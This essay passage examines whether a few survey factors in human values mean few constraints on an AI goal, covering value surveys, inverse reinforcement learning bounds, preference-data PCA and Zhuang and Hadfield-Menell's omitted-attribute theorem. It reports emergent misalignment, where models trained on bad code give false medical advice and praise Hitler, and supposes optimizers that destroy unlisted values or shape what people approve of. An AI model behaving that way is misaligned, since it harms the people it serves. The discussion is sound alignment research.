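The published quartiles for all 19 values allow a rough estimate of how much the groups have in common. If the averages for each value are roughly normally distributed across groups, the common ranking accounts for about five-sixths of the variance in these averages, and differences between groups account for the rest. Much of the agreement comes from the low ranking of tradition and the two kinds of power. Without these three values, the common ranking accounts for about two-thirds of the variance.

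These averages come mostly from convenience samples. They also failed the strictest test of measurement invariance, so translation or answering habits may have shifted some of them. Small shifts would not reverse the gap between caring and dominance, which is more than two points on a six-point scale, but they could easily change the order of caring and dependability.

Schwartz and Bardi argue that researchers need the common ranking to interpret any one group correctly. A group with an average of 0.5 for caring would be in the lowest quarter of the 49 groups, but it might well rank caring first among the 19 values. A researcher who looked only at that group could wrongly conclude that it was unusually caring. A factor score would put the group low on caring even if caring was its highest priority.

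### Overlap between groups

Paul Hanel, Gregory Maio and Antony Manstead published another measure of similarity in 2019. They compared groups that differed in gender, age, education, income, country or religion on 22 measures, including values, moral attitudes and trust. For each pair of groups, they calculated how much the two distributions of answers overlapped. The average overlap was more than 90%.

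Such figures are easier to interpret with the formula for the overlap between two normal distributions of equal spread. If their averages differ by *d* standard deviations, the overlap is 2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below *x*. A difference of 0.2 gives an overlap of 92%. Even a difference of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, gives an overlap of 69%.

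As with progressives and conservatives in the Moral Machine, though, similar groups can still contain people who disagree widely. Hanel's result shows that we can infer little about a person's values from their country or education. Identifying the values that nearly everyone shares also requires looking at how much answers vary within groups.

### Cooperation in 60 societies

Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested whether 60 societies agreed on particular moral rules. They searched anthropologists' written records of these societies for the seven kinds of cooperative behaviour in Curry's theory, such as helping family, returning favours and respecting property. They found 962 cases in which the record indicated whether people considered the behaviour good or bad, and in 961 of them people considered it good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where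 people admired open theft because it showed dominance.

This is strong evidence that societies agree on whether each of the seven behaviours is good or bad. If a survey covered only this, almost everyone would give the same answers and there would be no factors to find, even though people would still have the seven concerns and all the rules they build on them.

The study gives less evidence about how much weight people attach to each rule. Two societies can consider it good to help family and to divide things fairly, yet disagree about whether a mayor may give a contract to a sister. The study also searched for only seven behaviours, so it could not reveal an eighth that everyone approves of. Some societies' records did not mention all seven, which could mean that a rule was absent or that the anthropologist did not write it down.

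Universal rules are easy to leave out of a written record. Yudkowsky has remarked that no anthropologist excitedly reports that a newly discovered tribe eats food and tells stories. Survey researchers have a similar reason to omit questions that everyone would answer the same way.

### Would evolution make values universal?

Schwartz and Bardi explain the common ranking by what societies need to function. In a 2008 essay, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky gave a biological reason to expect shared values, drawing on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. His argument concerns complex adaptations, such as the eye, which depend on many genes working together.

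Suppose a mental mechanism needs six genes, and each is present in 10% of the population independently of the others. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so only one person in a million would have all six. A gene that is useful only with the other five would almost never help its carrier, so natural selection would not spread it.

Complex mechanisms therefore have to evolve in steps. A first gene spreads because it is useful by itself. Once nearly everyone has it, a second gene that depends on the first can be useful to most of its carriers, so it spreads too, and then a third. By the end, almost every member of the species has the whole mechanism. People can still differ in single genes that adjust how it works, but they should not have entirely different mechanisms.

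If this is right, factor analysis of people's values would mostly detect the adjustments. Similarly, measurements of many people's bodies would give a factor for overall size but none for having a heart, since everyone has one. The factors alone would therefore be an incomplete description of the body.

The argument applies only to machinery that needs many interdependent genes, and it does not establish which values depend on such machinery. A preference for democracy over monarchy, for instance, is too recent to be itself an adaptation. Universal genes also do not guarantee that everyone has the same active mechanism, because genes can switch between complete designs that everyone carries, as they do in the development of male and female bodies.

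People can share a mechanism without sharing what it produces. Nearly all children have the capacity to learn a language, but they grow up speaking different ones. If all children also have a capacity to absorb the moral rules of the people around them, one child could grow up believing that eating meat after a father's death is a serious wrong, while another sees nothing wrong with it.

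## Does a small number of factors mean few constraints on a goal?

The argument that human values place few constraints on a goal has three parts. The same few factors recur in surveys from very different countries. They may recur because people inherit only a few basic drives. And where values are correlated, a goal that meets one requirement tends to meet the others.

The third claim has the largest effect on the arithmetic. Almost no goal would meet 50 independent requirements by chance, but many goals can meet all 50 if a single factor governs them. For example, if the weights goals put on 50 things are normally distributed and correlate at 0.9, about 23% of goals put at least the median weight on every one.

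*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, published in January 2026 by the LessWrong user Gunnar_Zarncke, develops the claim about inherited drives. Zarncke argues that evolution channelled human motivation through a few narrow "bottlenecks", so that tiny genetic changes could alter behaviour. A machine that observes people would then need to learn only what passes through those bottlenecks. Zarncke sees the inconsistency of human preferences as a good sign, though many writers regard it as an obstacle to alignment, because compressing many aims into a few channels would produce inconsistency. Zarncke is confident in the direction of this argument but not in its numbers, and offers no genetic evidence for the bottlenecks.

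### Ten dimensions or a thousand

The numbers come from a formula by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They studied machines that learn a task, such as driving on a motorway, by watching an expert. They assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of *k* known features, such as keeping a safe distance and staying in the middle lane. The machine knows the features but not the weights. It will probably do nearly as well as the expert if the number of demonstrations *m* satisfies

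*m* ≥ 2*k* / (*ε*(1 − *γ*))<sup>2</sup> × ln(2*k*/*δ*)

Here *ε* is the acceptable shortfall in total reward, *δ* is the chance of failure, and *γ* sets how far ahead the expert looks, which is about 10 steps for 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99. Zarncke sets *ε* to 0.1 and *δ* to 0.05, which gives these results:

| | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| **About 10 steps ahead** | 1.2 million | 212 million |
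| **About 100 steps ahead** | 120 million | 21 billion |

Zarncke concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion demonstrations, but that the problem may be solvable if values have few enough dimensions to cut that number by a factor of about 200.

The formula does not support such a sharp contrast. Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, not that they are all necessary. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, later proved a bound without the factor of *k* in front, so the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of *k*. Going from 10 dimensions to 1,000 then multiplies that number by 1.8 instead of 177. They believe the same improvement applies to Abbeel and Ng's method.

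Zarncke also describes an *ε* of 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but it is much stricter than that. The total reward can be as high as 10 for the shorter horizon and 100 for the longer one, so 0.1 is 1% of the maximum for the shorter horizon and 0.1% for the longer. With a tolerance of 10% of the maximum, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 dimensions and 2.1 million for 1,000 dimensions, for either horizon.

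More importantly for survey evidence, *k* counts considerations rather than factors. If every driver in the country had the same two weights, one for distance and one for lane position, a survey of those drivers would find no factors, but a machine that learned from one driver would still have to estimate both weights.

Zarncke proposes a test in which people compare many pairs of options that involve values, and researchers measure how well a growing number of the answers predicts the rest. If values have about ten dimensions, the accuracy of these predictions should level off after roughly 150 comparisons.

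The result would depend on what information the predictor started with. A model with no information about people would have to learn every consideration, including the shared ones, while a model that started with the average person's weights, as in Kim and colleagues' study of the Moral Machine, would only have to learn how this person differs. Their accuracy could level off at very different points for the same person. Average accuracy can also level off while a model still gets unusual cases badly wrong, as in the case of the pregnant woman and the cat.

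### What the preference data decomposed

Zarncke also cites a study of preference data, *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It used about 550,000 pairs of chatbot answers. People had chosen the preferred answer in some pairs, and GPT models had chosen it in others. The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, subtracted the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's, and ran a principal component analysis on the differences.

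The analysis did not use data on who chose which answer, so the components describe how answers differ inside a language model, not how people differ from each other. A large component could reflect any common difference between answers, such as length, whether or not anyone cares about it. The analysis also doesn't show which end of a component people prefer. Luo and colleagues point out that researchers have to try each component in both directions to find out.

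The derivation assumes that the average difference between chosen and rejected answers is zero, which researchers can ensure by subtracting the average. But if everybody preferred honest answers, that preference would appear mainly in the average. Subtracting the average would remove what the judges agree on, much as correlations between questionnaire items are unaffected by the items' average ratings.

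The number of components equals the length of the embedding, which was 2,048 for one model and 4,096 for another. Luo and colleagues turned the 100 largest components into scoring rules and tested them on new pairs of answers. Most of the best rules came from the first 40 components. With the smaller model, one rule identified the more entertaining answer 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a single score trained in the usual way. This comparison somewhat overstates the components' advantage, because the researchers picked the best of the 100 rules after seeing the test results.

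They avoided this problem in a second test, where they used five examples of a quality such as humour to decide how much weight to give each of the 100 rules. With the smaller model, accuracy averaged 90% across five qualities, compared with 71% for the single score. But 100 randomly chosen directions, weighted in the same way, reached 85%, so much of the improvement came from having many directions, whether or not they were principal components. Using more than 100 components improved accuracy only slightly.

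These results do suggest that a chatbot can adapt to many preferences with far fewer than 2,048 numbers. But they don't support a figure as low as ten, and they concern only the quality of answers in conversation, which is a small part of what people value.

### From drives to values

The genome's small size is another reason to expect few inherited drives. A commenter on *The Big Picture of Alignment (Talk Part 1)* summarizes the argument that whatever generates human values and cannot be learned from the environment should amount to at most tens or hundreds of things, each about as complex as a fuzzy face detector. The commenter asks whether this contradicts the idea that values are complex.

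A small number of factors need not mean few constraints on a goal, because people can learn many values from a few drives. Suppose two children in different families inherit the same drive, a wish for approval. One learns to be brave, keep promises and never waste food, while the other learns to value prayer, modesty and success at school. As adults, both may care about these things for their own sake, and a machine with information only about the wish for approval could not predict what either of them would mind losing.

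*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), a speculative essay that draws on neuroscience and machine learning, similarly describes values as mainly concepts that people learn through language and then connect to low-level reward signals. A commenter on Zarncke's post argues that a simple reward system does not limit how complicated learned values can be, because what a brain learns also depends on its experience, which contains an enormous amount of information. The commenter adds that any effective learner must favour simple solutions, which could make values somewhat simple even without a genetic bottleneck.

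Inferring a small number of drives from a small number of factors is also unreliable. In Thomson's model of intelligence, thousands of separate causes can produce a single factor, so a few factors could come from many drives. A few drives could also produce many values.

### Requirements nobody disagrees about

Even if each factor did correspond to one drive, the factors would cover only the requirements on which people differ. Suppose the residents of the hypothetical town have 50 requirements for the machine that runs it, and disagree about only two, one of which is taxes. If the machine handled those two perfectly and had an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the other 48, its chance of meeting all 48 would be about four in a quadrillion.

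Shared requirements may be easier to teach than disputed ones, since every teacher gives the same lesson. But the number of shared requirements can't be inferred from the number of factors.

### Parks and libraries

Correlations also make a small number of factors seem safer than it is. Suppose a survey finds that residents' ratings of parks and libraries correlate at 0.9. One component accounts for 95% of the variance, and the researcher calls it "public amenities". The local council then puts a machine in charge of a budget of 100 and rewards it only for spending on parks. The machine spends all 100 on parks, leaving nothing for libraries.

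The correlation of 0.9 means that people who like parks also tend to like libraries, perhaps because both appeal to parents of young children. But the machine chooses among budgets, where every extra pound for parks is a pound less for libraries. Across all the ways of spending the full 100, the two amounts correlate at exactly −1.

Suppose each resident's benefit is √*p* + √*l*, where *p* and *l* are the sums spent on parks and libraries. The square roots make extra spending on an amenity help less as spending on it rises. With a budget of 100, an even split gives a benefit of 14.1, and spending everything on parks gives 10. If residents needed both amenities to benefit at all, so that the formula was √(*p* × *l*), an even split would give 50 and spending everything on parks would give zero. The survey result is the same under both formulas.

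Pursuing one good can require providing another. A machine that maximised how long people live would have to provide clean water, because dirty water kills people. This would be true regardless of how people's ratings of the two correlated. The machine would have no such reason to provide libraries, even if everyone who valued long life also valued books.

### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and a robot receives a goal that includes only some of them. The person benefits from more of any attribute, but more of it uses up more of a shared resource, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot keeps improving the world according to its goal for as long as it can.

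If this process converges, every attribute missing from the robot's goal ends up at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve something in its goal, so the process would not yet have converged.

That outcome may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable, but the main theorem gives a condition under which it is harmful. Suppose that, for any level of utility, the possible states of the world at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction leads to a world that is impossible or bad. Then for any incomplete goal and any target, however low, the person's utility eventually falls below the target, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, so this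 loss is not guaranteed if the condition fails. Diminishing benefits and rising costs are typical reasons for the condition to hold.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

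Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for the other two attributes, a total of 16. At first the system increases the total, because revenue and engagement are low and raising them takes little from the other two. The total peaks at 20, when all four attributes reach 5. If the other two attributes can't go below zero, the system continues until they reach zero and revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. Someone who stopped watching at the peak would have thought the goal was good.

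The theorem does not require *L* to be large. A robot can ruin a world with two attributes if its goal includes only one of them. A low count would still help, because a designer is more likely to list all the attributes if there are five than if there are 500, but the count has to include everything people care about.

Even under these assumptions, an incomplete goal can benefit the person. If the goal weights the listed attributes as the person does and the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its current level, any gain measured by the goal is also a gain for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The person can also keep revising the goal so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. This works if the robot acts slowly enough for the person to react and does not waste resources.

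The two methods can be combined, so that the robot holds fixed every attribute the goal doesn't mention and the person keeps updating the goal. A goal that mentions only two attributes at a time will then lead to the best possible world, however many attributes there are. The goal can therefore be very short at any one moment, but the person must still keep the full list in mind to know which attributes currently matter most and least.

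The guarantee of unlimited loss also requires that an omitted attribute can fall very far. Abbeel and Ng assumed limits on rewards in each situation, and in their setting the loss from a missing feature is at most proportional to the feature's largest effect on the reward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that an incomplete goal is not necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. For example, a chess program's goal omits nearly everything people care about, but the program can only move chess pieces.

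### Correlations among trained goals

The arithmetic at the start of this section depends on whether requirements correlate across the goals that training might produce. People's values correlate because people share genes, upbringings and circumstances. Training involves different causes and could produce different correlations. Zarncke accepts that AI systems are designed and may have no such bottleneck, and that those with one may still generalise to values humans cannot live with.

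Some evidence from trained models favours the optimists. One commenter on the post cites research on *emergent misalignment*, in which language models trained to write bad code also began to give false medical advice and praise Hitler. One or a few directions in the model's internal activity often control this behaviour. The commenter suggests there could also be "emergent alignment", in which a model trained to behave well in many ways also behaves well in others.

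This is better evidence than any survey of people, because it concerns goals or dispositions that training produces. It suggests that some failures come as a package, so a developer who prevents one may prevent several. But the examples are all things that most text on the internet treats as bad. They don't show whether the package also includes values that people seldom write about, such as not wanting to relive the same day forever.

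### Why one direction can hold a lot of information

Another commenter on the post objects that these findings do not show that values are simple. A model probably also has only one direction for "elephant", or very few. That direction measures how much the current text has to do with elephants. Nobody could explain elephants to an alien with a single 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values. The number is useful only to a model that already contains information about what elephants are.

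A chess program similarly sums up any position in one number that estimates who is winning. That number is one dimension, but the rules for calculating it may fill a large program. The number of dimensions is therefore different from the *description length*, the amount of information needed to specify something.

A commenter in the same discussion gives an upper limit on the description length. A model with eight billion parameters fits into eight gigabytes and contains a decent approximation of goodness, along with much else. The approximation therefore takes up at most 64 billion bits, though it could still need far more than 16. The same commenter guesses that fewer than ten components might account for most of the variation in how good people think actions are. Both claims can be true, since each component could take a great deal of information to specify.

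Even the number of dimensions can understate how many things a model represents. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes an imaginary language model that represents 1,000 animals in a space of only 50 dimensions. At most 50 of the animals' directions could be at right angles to each other, so many must overlap. The model can still tell the animals apart if few come up at once.

The difference also matters for another result that Zarncke cites. *Alignment is Localized* reports that four components with about 15% of the variance reproduce nearly the whole effect of preference training on a model. If the model had already learned what helpful and harmful answers look like, training might only have had to change how much the model uses that knowledge.

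The optimists have a good answer to this. A LessWrong user called beren argues that language models already understand human values well, as people express them in language, so training only has to give those values priority over other concepts in the model. If so, a long description of human values is no obstacle, because the model has already learned it.

This reply gives grounds for hope, but it does not depend on a low count. It would work just as well if human values had 1,000 dimensions, provided the model had learned them all. It also requires that training pick out the right concept. "What people value" and "what people approve of when asked" may lead to the same answer in nearly every training example, but to different answers when a system can influence what people approve of.

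### How close is close enough?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) objects to the assumption that small errors in a goal are disastrous. Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole value. Grace compares this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose does not look human. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but machine learning systems trained on photographs almost never do. Likewise, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, while a system that learns from a lot of human behaviour would probably make smaller and less strange mistakes.

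The parks and libraries example supports part of this. Suppose a machine learns the residents' benefit formula but gives parks a weight of 1.1 and libraries 0.9, when both should be 1. It maximises 1.1√*p* + 0.9√*l* and spends about 60 on parks and 40 on libraries. The residents' benefit falls from 14.14 to 14.07, or about 0.5%. Even if the machine weights parks twice as heavily as libraries, the benefit falls by only about 5%. Leaving libraries out entirely reduces the benefit by 29%.

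But a goal can include every value and still go badly wrong. Suppose the machine's goal has the same weights, 1.1 and 0.9, but leaves out the square roots, which represent the diminishing benefit of extra spending. The machine then maximises 1.1*p* + 0.9*l*, spends everything on parks, and causes the full 29% loss. Yudkowsky's example of boredom is much the same, since an experience is worth less the more often one repeats it.

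Such an error might be hard to notice during training. If the town has always spent between 40 and 60 on parks, the residents' benefit has never varied by more than 0.5%, so it is hard to infer the square roots from past budgets. This is a small example of Carlsmith's worry that goals which agree in familiar situations diverge when a powerful optimiser searches more widely. Grace's faces do not test this worry, because generating a typical face is a different task from searching all possible images for the one that scores highest as a face.

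The risk therefore depends mainly on how a system uses what it learned. Small errors in its values should stay small if it mostly imitates human choices, but if it searches for extremes, it may find the cases where those errors matter most. Grace also doubts that AI systems will all be maximisers of this kind, and thinks businesses may prefer systems that achieve what users want without drastic side effects.

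### Disagreement as evidence of tolerance

Grace also argues that differences between people widen the range of acceptable values for an AI system. People would probably still have somewhat different values even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore occupy a region rather than a single point. If an AI system's values fell inside that region, a future shaped by them should be no worse in expectation than one shaped by some other human.

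A factor with a large variance in survey answers is a direction in which people differ widely and still live together, so a goal may be able to vary a good deal there. If the answers have only two large factors, that is evidence that a goal can vary widely in those two directions but less in all the others, where people differ less. A goal could therefore have many tight constraints even if surveys find few factors.

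A strong correlation between two values narrows the range of human values instead of removing a requirement on the goal. If the correlation between how much people value parks and how much they value libraries is 0.9, people vary a lot in how much they value the two overall but very little in how much they prefer one to the other. Suppose a goal's weight on parks is 1.5 standard deviations above the human average and its weight on libraries is 1.5 below. About 87% of people fall within 1.5 standard deviations of the average on either rating, so neither weight is unusual by itself. But the gap between the two is 6.7 times its standard deviation in the population. If the ratings are normally distributed, probably nobody on Earth has this combination of values.

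A goal outside the human region may still be acceptable. People may agree about something by accident and not mind if others do it differently. Differences between people therefore give a minimum for how much difference they can tolerate, but their agreement does not establish a maximum.

The minimum itself may be too lenient for a powerful system. People with extreme values are tolerable partly because others can usually resist them, vote against them or refuse to trade with them. Grace notes that incentives keep even quite evil people from doing much that others object to, and that the range of values incentives can control is probably smaller for more capable beings.

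### The inference that survives

A low factor count does suggest that a system can be adapted to different people with little information about each one. Suppose the system already accounts for what people share and how much each consideration matters to the average person. If people differ mainly along a few factors, a few well-chosen questions will reveal much of what is distinctive about a new user. Luo and colleagues' experiment with five examples per quality illustrates the same idea, though its components came from answers rather than people.

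A small number of factors makes it easier to describe how people differ. In the town with 50 requirements, two numbers are enough to describe a resident's positions on taxes and the other disputed issue. A system would still need to be given the 48 shared requirements, such as clean water, because the two numbers don't cover them.
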